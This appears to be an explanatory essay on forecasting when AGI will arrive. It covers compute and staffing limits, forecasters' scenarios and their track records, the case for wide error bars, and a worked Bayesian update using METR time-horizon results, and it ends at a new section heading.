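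A shortage of skilled staff could also limit chip production, but that limit seems far off. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that staff shortages will probably keep cumulative computing capacity below 10^36 operations by 2034. That ceiling is 50 million times the 2 × 10^28 operations that Todd expects a leading training run to use in about 2028.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also expect growth in compute and staff to slow. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), lower projections for both made the group's forecast date for a superhuman AI coder about one year later.

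### Ways around the limits

If AI earned trillions of dollars, companies could pay to remove some of these bottlenecks. The machines needed to make each gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, by Patel's estimate, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Even if ASML doubled its prices, the total would rise by only 2–3%. But a fab takes two to three years to build, and ASML's suppliers, such as the lens maker Carl Zeiss, have been through earlier booms and busts and haven't tried to expand massively. High revenue in 2029 would therefore do little to increase chip production in 2030. It seems more likely to shorten a slowdown in the early 2030s than to prevent one.

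AI could also replace scarce researchers, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has started to speed up their work. Epoch AI estimates that companies' capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while their compute grew 2.6x. But automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not hold them back. However, a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that progress might not take off at once even after AI automates research, because millions of virtual researchers can't do every step at the same time.

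Someone could also discover a new method that needs far less compute. This could happen in any year, though researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. If the discovery came late, developers could apply it on a huge scale, since computing power grows fivefold in four years even at 50% a year. Kokotajlo suspects that progress after a late breakthrough could be extremely fast for this reason. The possibility of a new method is a good reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to decline gradually after 2030 rather than collapse.

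### Three scenarios

Todd sums up his view in three scenarios. In the fast one, AI has transformative effects within a few years, because current trends continue and AI speeds up its own development at least a little. In the medium one, AI is close to AGI when growth in compute and staff slows, and still reaches it in the early 2030s. In the long one, AI becomes much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do long, messy work. The economy can't supply enough compute to fix this soon, and life stays fairly normal for decades.

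In October 2026 he put 40% on fast, 30% on medium and 30% on long, assuming no major pause. He calls these numbers very rough and says they can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They predate METR's assessment of Anthropic. The illustrative calculations below start the forecast in January 2027 and take fast to mean AGI by the end of 2029, medium to mean 2030 to 2035, and long to mean later or never.

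If 2029 ends without AGI, only the medium and long scenarios remain, which together had 60% of the original probability. The chance of AGI before 2036 is then 30/60, or 50%, down from 70% at the start of 2027.

The chance of no AGI in 2027–2029 is 60%, so the average yearly chance of AGI, h, satisfies (1 − h)^3 = 0.6, and h is about 16%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the chance of none in 2030–2035 is 50%, so (1 − h)^6 = 0.5, and h is about 11%.

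If the yearly chance of AGI stayed at 16%, waiting for it would be much like rolling a die once a year until it shows a six. The next roll has the same chance as the first, however many have failed, so we would learn nothing about the years ahead by waiting.

| | Todd's probabilities | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance in 2027–2029 | 16% | 16% |
| Yearly chance in 2030–2035 | 11% | 16% |
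| In January 2027: chance of AGI within six years | 58% | 64% |
| In January 2030, without AGI so far: chance within six years | 50% | 64% |
| In January 2027: median date | mid-2031 | early 2031 |
| In January 2030, without AGI so far: median date | end of 2035 | early 2034 |

Three years without AGI move the median date back by exactly three years if the yearly chance is constant, but by more than four years under Todd's probabilities.

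### What a quiet year should change

The die comparison works only if the forecaster knows the yearly chance. Suppose instead that she thinks AGI is equally likely to be close, with a 30% chance each year, or far off, with a 2% chance each year. Her overall chance for the first year is 16%. After three years without AGI, she should give only a 27% chance that AGI is close, and her overall chance for the next year falls to about 9%. This happens even though compute and staff have grown as fast as ever, because she has learned that AGI is probably harder than she had expected.

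A single year without AGI should change a forecast less. With Todd's numbers, if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, the probability of the fast scenario drops from 40% to 29%, while medium and long each rise from 30% to 36%. Medium and long remain equally likely because neither has AGI arriving in 2027. This outcome wouldn't refute the forecast, which gave it an 84% chance.

If a year is quiet because of a deliberate pause, the yearly chance could rise again once work resumes. The limits on chips and staff also don't take effect on a fixed date. The period of high yearly chances could last into the 2030s if TSMC and ASML expand faster than Patel expects, or end before 2029 if a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips.

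## What experts and forecasters predict, and how accurate they have been

Todd's three scenarios are one person's judgement, and the largest surveys give later dates. The typical AI researcher or professional forecaster in them expects human-level AI in the 2040s or later, while the heads of several AI companies expect it within a few years. Over the past two years, most of these groups underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, but it is less clear that they are wrong about AGI.

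### Current forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from answers given in December 2024. The project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

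The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel in April and May 2026. The panel's experts come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and its superforecasters have exceptional records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled a smaller group of 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

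| Who | When they answered | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
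| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists, 24% expect it within two years, 19% in three to five |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |

Cybernews set a much lower bar than AI Impacts, and its respondents had seen almost two more years of progress. About two-thirds of them said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. Some may expect the breakthrough soon, but we can't tell from a quick online poll whether they had thought it through.

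The LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, or roughly 20% without that condition, so they see AGI before 2030 as unlikely. They do expect AI to matter a great deal without it. On a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for the importance of technologies, they gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of agriculture. (The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so the comparison is loose.)

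The Institute's next two surveys, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects. The spring figures therefore appear to be the panel's latest dates for AGI, and they predate METR's assessment of Anthropic by half a year.

Company leaders expect AGI much sooner. When the first LEAP results came out, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. But leaders seldom state a threshold and a probability of reaching it. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight", which no outcome in the next few years could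 clearly prove right or wrong.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. Since machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, the second date should be no later than the first.

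The researchers instead gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the following survey, those dates were 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of trust, responsibility and dealing with clients, which they forget when they think about a list of tasks.

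Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts gives half its respondents a set of probabilities and asks for the matching years, and does the reverse for the other half. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. For machines doing every task, respondents who named a year put the 50% point 20 years away, at the median. Respondents who gave probabilities said 30% for 20 years ahead and reached 50% only for 40 years ahead. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the difference comes from the question and not from who answered it.

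Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one distribution, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that the tasks figure had received far more publicity than the occupations figure. He also recommends reporting how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Quoting 2047 as the year AI researchers expect AGI relies on the tasks question alone and omits nearly all of this disagreement. But answers to that question also gave a 20% chance by 2031, so the survey did not show that researchers had ruled out early AGI.

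The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, from slow to rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of that year, so the answers are not probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who is certain that reality will fall between the slow and moderate scenarios, but expects the panel to split 70 to 30 over which is closer, would answer 70% and 30% even though she has no doubt about how AI will progress. After readers criticised this, the Institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

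The correct answer to the panel's AGI question also depends on when panelists agree that AGI has arrived. If they are slow to recognise it, or argue for years about whether a system meets the definition "in every occupation", the answer will be later than AGI's actual arrival.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted risks to humanity and many shorter-term developments. It announced the first accuracy results in September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, and the experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

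Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found the same kind of error on most of the questions. That pattern is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single surprise would be, because events with a 2% chance do happen.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
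| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
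| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI Impacts' researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders overestimated it slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts were closer than AI Impacts' researchers. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially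 help to, by 2040. Todd himself had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but on this kind of test it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Three more doublings would bring the score to 32%, while adding two points each time would bring it to only 10%.

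These explanations also mean that some of the errors in the table share a cause. A forecaster who wrongly expected the faster trend to fade would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Todd also took part in the debate he is scoring, though he does report results that don't favour him. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

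The LEAP panel still seems to expect growth in time horizons to slow. When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR published the 3.1-hour result for Mythos before the survey closed. For a horizon of eight hours, the experts' median year was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that growth will slow to about one doubling every three years. If the longest horizon instead keeps doubling every four to seven months from the Mythos result, it will pass eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027. Whether it does will be one of the earliest clear tests of whether the panel has corrected its error.

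*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It describes in detail how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later raised to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

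At 65% of the scenario's pace, something it placed two years after publication would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. That delay of about a year is small compared with the decades that separate *AI 2027* from LEAP's median. But the parts of the scenario that have come due are mostly about gradual growth in abilities and revenue. The group's grades don't yet cover the sudden acceleration that the later chapters depend on.

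### Sources of bias

Forecasts of early AGI help company leaders attract investors and staff. The leaders also see unreleased models and internal research data months before anyone else, which may be why they have been nearly right about short-term progress. It is unclear whether this advantage extends to forecasting AGI. If Amodei's forecast slipped in the same proportion as the leaders' six-month forecasts, the two years from January 2025 to the end of 2026 would become two to six years, ending as late as early 2031.

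AI researchers have less to gain, but few of them study the future of AI. In 2023 only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which treats the forecasts as rough estimates. AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague, but it has found some differences in who replies. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to answer and expected human-level AI sooner, which makes the published date slightly too late.

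Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. This probably also makes the date later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the date too early.

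Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly in geopolitics, where forecasters often do well by assuming that next year will look much like this one. That assumption works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. Most superforecasters also know less about the technology than the experts do. In the tournament, the probability they gave to an AI winning a gold medal was about a quarter of the experts' figure.

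People who forecast AGI for a living, or who work on the dangers of advanced AI, know the evidence best. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose such work, and Mother Jones describes them as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested. When several of them announced earlier dates in November 2026, they were largely reacting to one report and to each other. They still disagree. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat below 50%.

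80,000 Hours concludes from its review that no group is especially reliable and that each has different weaknesses. Averaging the groups doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how many groups of each kind one includes.

### From benchmark questions to the date of AGI

A forecast of AGI depends on judging both how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. The forecasting questions that have resolved so far mostly test judgements of speed. The LEAP experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, which was 24 years away when they gave it. Even if they were right about the distance but assumed only half the true pace, AGI would arrive in 12 years, around 2038, still well after 2030.

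They could equally be wrong about the distance, in either direction. Sceptics mainly doubt that AI can handle messy work and learn on the job, and the questions Todd scored hardly cover either. The forecasts of GDP and employment are more relevant, and the cautious majority got those right. But companies adopt new technology slowly, so being right over 18 months is only weak evidence.

It would also be a mistake to weight each group's AGI date by how accurately the group predicted benchmark results. Superforecasters did worse than experts in Todd's comparison, yet they now give slightly earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon. They may have learned from their errors and become more accurate than their past record suggests.

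How far these results should move a forecaster's date therefore depends on why she chose it. If she chose 2050 because she thought AI would need until the 2050s to solve a famous mathematical problem, she has lost her main reason and should move the date much earlier. She should move it much less if she chose it because she doubts that AI can learn a job the way a new employee does.

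## Why forecasts of AGI need wide error bars

Informed people's forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and we can't tell who is right from their records on short-term questions. Toby Ord thinks a forecaster should therefore spread probability over a wide range of dates instead of picking a side. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he calls this having "broad timelines".

### Ord's argument

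1. Smart, informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, even though they have all been revising their views as evidence comes in.
2. No individual has good grounds to dismiss the others.
3. Many of these people are very unsure of the date themselves.
4. So a forecaster should give substantial probability to a wide range of dates.

The disagreement matters more because neither side seems to be ignoring the evidence. Ord says that both sides have moved in the same direction, and that many people who once saw no sign of AGI within 30 years now expect it in 10 or 20. They still disagree partly because they interpret the same facts differently. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes two people who both knew that AI was bad at acting on its own. One thought this showed how complex such abilities are, partly on evolutionary grounds. The other, Matthew Barnett,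 thought more computing power and better training might soon fix it. Another year of the same failures would not settle their disagreement, because both views allow for it.

Philosophers call people who are about equally informed and equally good at judging evidence "epistemic peers". When two peers disagree, each should expect to be the more accurate one only about half the time. Someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029 is assuming that peers who disagree with her are almost certainly wrong. Experts who forecast AGI also come from different fields, and no one knows all of these fields well enough to judge every argument.

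Even the best-known advocates of early dates for AGI allow that it could come much later. In Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. For superintelligence, his interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165, according to a comment on the Forethought essay.

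Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gave the same figures in a July 2026 interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and added that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The third premise supports the conclusion even without the other two. Anyone who adopted the forecast Kokotajlo made in early 2026 would have had to allow that AGI might arrive after 2050. The second premise is more open to dispute because it assumes that the people who disagree are peers.

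### Where the uncertainty comes from

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how good it has to become to count as AGI. METR's time horizons show how these two uncertainties combine. The calculation in section 2 started from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The table below extends it to a faster doubling time and a longer horizon. Reaching a horizon of H hours takes log₂(H / 3.1) doublings.

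| Horizon that AGI requires | Doublings | 3-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 5.75 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | July 2029 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

A three-month doubling time is a little faster than the recent trend, so it allows for some further acceleration. Seven months is the average since 2019. Both doubling times and all three horizons are plausible, yet the earliest and latest dates they produce are almost six years apart.

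The two uncertainties also compound each other. A slower doubling time alone delays the October 2027 date by 23 months, and a longer horizon alone delays it by 21. Together they delay it by 71 months, because the wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each. This helps explain why AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates. The date in the middle of the table, June 2029, is 20 months after the earliest date but 51 months before the latest.

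Ord doubts that anyone can say which row is right. AI has mastered one benchmark after another, but there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. He points out that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over all of that work, but the harder parts of mathematics remained.

Ord's threshold is vague too. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Forethought essay objects that his three examples of transformative AI (a possible takeover, mass unemployment and faster technological progress) could arrive years apart, and would want a separate distribution for each. Ord agrees that they could arrive at different times, but he doesn't think a precise definition would help. The date when AI can replace 99% of remote jobs, for instance, may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people. A forecaster would still have to work out how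 that date relates to the changes that matter.

AI may also become very intelligent some time before it can do senior jobs. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who still has to learn how a particular company works and live through a few crises. He guesses that this could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Every date in the table is also based on the assumptions that horizons grow at a steady exponential rate and that some finite horizon is enough for AGI, though Lifland and colleagues are unsure of this even for an Automated Coder. A small doubt about these assumptions makes the late end of a forecast much later. If a forecaster sees more than a 10% chance that horizons are a poor guide and AGI is 30 years away, her 80% interval has to extend at least 30 years, whatever the table shows.

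Events outside AI research, such as a war over Taiwan, a financial crash or a long pause, could also change the date. Ord notes that the nine years before his essay brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and that language models didn't exist when those years began. If, for illustration, each year carried a 3% chance of a shock that held AI back for several years, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Forecasts that extrapolate past trends usually leave out such shocks.

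### Why people's intervals are too narrow

People also tend to underestimate their own uncertainty, which psychologists call overprecision. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes it as putting too much probability close to one's favoured answer. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and have them give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, according to Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence*.

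Professional forecasters are overconfident too. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions about the US economy since 1968. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these predictions and found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

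*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro, reports more mixed results from the same survey. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times the variance the forecasters expected, so a typical error was 1.4 to 2 times as large as they expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they slightly overestimated their errors. The results for the longer-range forecasts are uncertain, and for inflation the data don't rule out that forecasters judged their accuracy correctly.

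AGI forecasters are probably more overprecise than economists, because they forecast many years ahead and have never been able to check a forecast of AGI against the result. Nobody can measure how overprecise they are until AGI arrives, so the comparison with economists gives only a rough idea of how much wider their intervals should be.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between two and eight years from now, but ranges like hers contain the truth only half the time. If the possible dates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a true 90% range is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range on that scale. Her range extends from a midpoint of four years by a factor of two in each direction. The corrected range extends by a factor of about 5.4, from about nine months to 22 years.

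Correcting for overprecision moves the early end of the forecast earlier as well as the late end later. Overprecision is different from a bias in one direction. Campbell and Moore found little evidence of optimism in the economists' forecasts, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). In Todd's comparison, most AI forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Overprecision is therefore not a reason to expect AGI later.

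### Combining several views

Ord suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts would itself be a reasonable forecast. To build such a mixture, a forecaster writes down each view's cumulative probability for the same threshold and dates, weights each view by how likely it is to be right, and takes the weighted average at each date. The example below uses invented probabilities and equal weights.

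| View | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue and AI speeds up research | 60% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Progress slows as compute and staff run short | 30% | 50% | 62% | 78% |
| AI needs decades to learn messy work | 8% | 18% | 30% | 55% |
| Equal-weight mixture | 33% | 49% | 60% | 75% |

The mixture's median falls just after 2035, and its 80% interval ends after 2050. Averaging the three median dates would give a similar year but would not show the one-in-three chance of AGI by 2030.

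The 2030 forecast doesn't depend very strongly on the weights. If the forecaster counts the most sceptical view twice, the chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 33% to about 27%. If she counts the most aggressive view twice, it rises to about 40%. To get above 50%, she would have to give the aggressive view more than three-quarters of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other views.

Which views she includes matters more. Ten forecasters who all rely on METR's horizons and read each other's posts should not get ten shares of the weight, because if those horizons are misleading, all ten will be wrong. She should weight the different reasons for expecting a date, such as the three in the table, regardless of how many people hold each view.

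### Whether a wide forecast is any use

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI runs from next year to the next century. Ord imagines explaining it to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years", which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five.

But the summary leaves out the probabilities, which are useful. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would reach his threshold during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. An official who had assumed AGI was impossible before 2029 would have good reason to change her plans on learning the chance was 28%, even though later dates were more likely.

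Forecasters can also state a wide forecast simply. In a reply to a comment on the Forethought essay, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another commenter recommends giving the dates by which the chance of AGI reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. In the example above, those would be some time before 2030, about 2035 and about 2050.

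The main weakness of wide forecasts is that they are hard to prove wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, both Ord and someone who expected it in 2060 can say their forecasts allowed for that. Forecasters can partly make up for this by also predicting things they can check within a year or two, such as time horizons or revenue.

### When one side has better evidence

Ord's second premise fails if the people who disagree aren't peers. Someone who has seen a company's internal data, or has found an error in the other side's argument, has no reason to give both sides equal weight. One commenter on the essay gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks the arguments for this are good, though not clear-cut, and says deferring to other experts changes his forecast little. Deferring makes his distribution slightly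 wider and his median later, but also raises his probability for very early dates.

This position is reasonable, but it doesn't lead to a narrow forecast. The commenter himself leaves a 50% chance that full automation will take more than five years. Suppose a forecaster is confident that the other side is wrong, and gives 80% of the weight to the aggressive view in the table and 20% to the most sceptical one. Her forecast then puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50% and the chance of AGI after 2050 at about 15% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 45%), so her 80% interval still extends past 2050. For the interval to end by 2050, she would have to give the aggressive view at least 92% of the weight.

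Few people have evidence that strong, because the dispute is about both how fast AI is progressing and whether it will learn messy jobs that AI companies haven't tried to automate. Evidence from inside a company can show that progress is faster than outsiders think, but it is much less informative about the second question. People on both sides also tend to think their own evidence is better, and research on overprecision suggests that this feeling is unreliable.

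### Whether the evidence of late 2026 justifies narrower error bars

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their predicted dates so much earlier that a forecast extending to 2050 might seem out of date.

The assessment is a good reason to raise the probability of early dates, but a weaker reason to rule out late ones. In the example above, suppose the forecaster responds to the new evidence by giving the aggressive view 60% of the weight, the middle one 25% and the sceptical one 15%. Her chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 33% to 45%, and her chance of AGI after 2050 falls from 25% to 16%, so her 80% interval still extends past 2050. To move the end of the interval much earlier, she would need evidence that AI will soon master messy work. METR's estimate doesn't cover such work, and Naam's data are evidence against this.

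The forecasters who changed their forecasts most are still far from certain, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their own model did not predict the speed-up they infer from METR's report, which suggests that their earlier distribution was too narrow. Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but warns that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Cotra, who finds the acceleration alarming, agrees that the debate needs better and far more concrete evidence.

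In late 2026, forecasters disagree about whether reaching AGI will take one more year of the current methods or several new ideas. Their error bars, measured in years, will narrow if AGI gets close enough for them to agree on what is still missing.

### Why uncertainty is no excuse to pick a date or wait

Ord worries that a government minister who hears that experts think AGI could credibly arrive in anything from 3 to 100 years will choose whichever date suits her, since nobody can prove her wrong. He compares her to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano probably won't erupt, but the mayor can't responsibly plan as if that were certain.

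Planning only for the single most likely period is also a mistake. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought AGI was most likely to arrive during the next presidential term, but he gave that a 35% probability. A plan that worked only in that case would have had a 65% chance of failing. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when AGI arrives later than that.

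Ord thinks the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive will probably last until AI is already transforming the world. Anyone who waited until the date was clear would have time only for crude emergency measures. Slower preparations therefore have to start while their usefulness is still in doubt, and he thinks many projects needing five years or more remain worthwhile.

In the interview, Ord returns to the volcano and supposes that some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because the eruption may be ten years away, which would leave time to build them.

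## How new evidence should change a forecast

Even a forecast that ranges from next year to the next century should change as results come in. A result that is more likely if AGI is close than if it is decades away should move the forecast toward earlier dates, and how far depends on how much more likely the result is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is used to calculate the change.

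### Bayes' rule

For each hypothesis, the forecaster asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Statisticians call this the likelihood. She then calculates:

new probability = old probability × likelihood / overall probability of the evidence

A forecaster can update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

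This example uses Todd's three scenarios from section 5, with 40% on fast (AGI by the end of 2029), 30% on medium (2030 to 2035) and 30% on long (later or never). The test is whether an AI model has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours, or one work week, on METR's tasks by the end of 2027. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it has to double 3.7 times. It would reach 40 hours in about August 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in July 2028 if it doubled every seven. The deadline falls between those dates, so the test separates the faster trend from the slower one. A model will pass if the doubling time averages less than about 5.3 months.

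The numbers are illustrative, and the chances of a pass below are invented.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of a pass | Before × chance of a pass | After a pass | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 80% | 32% | 60% | 17% |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 15% | 28% | 32% |
| Long | 30% | 20% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| Total | 100% | | 53% | | |

The overall chance of a pass is 53%. After a pass, the fast scenario has 32/53 of the probability, or 60%. After a miss, it has 8/47, or 17%. The odds give the same answer: a pass is four times as likely under fast as under long, so the odds between those two go from 4:3 to 16:3. (The calculation leaves out the effect of another year passing without AGI, which section 5 covers.)

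The chance of a pass is below 100% in the fast scenario because progress might speed up only in 2028. It is well above zero in the long scenario because AI keeps getting better at clearly defined tasks there too, and most of METR's tasks are clearly defined. A forecaster who finds that second point very persuasive might put the three chances at 80%, 70% and 60%. A pass would then raise her probability of the fast scenario only to 45%, and a miss would lower it to 28%. Two people can therefore start from the same forecast, see the same result and, without either making a mistake, end up 15 percentage points apart because they disagree about how well METR's tasks predict AGI.

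### Conservation of expected evidence

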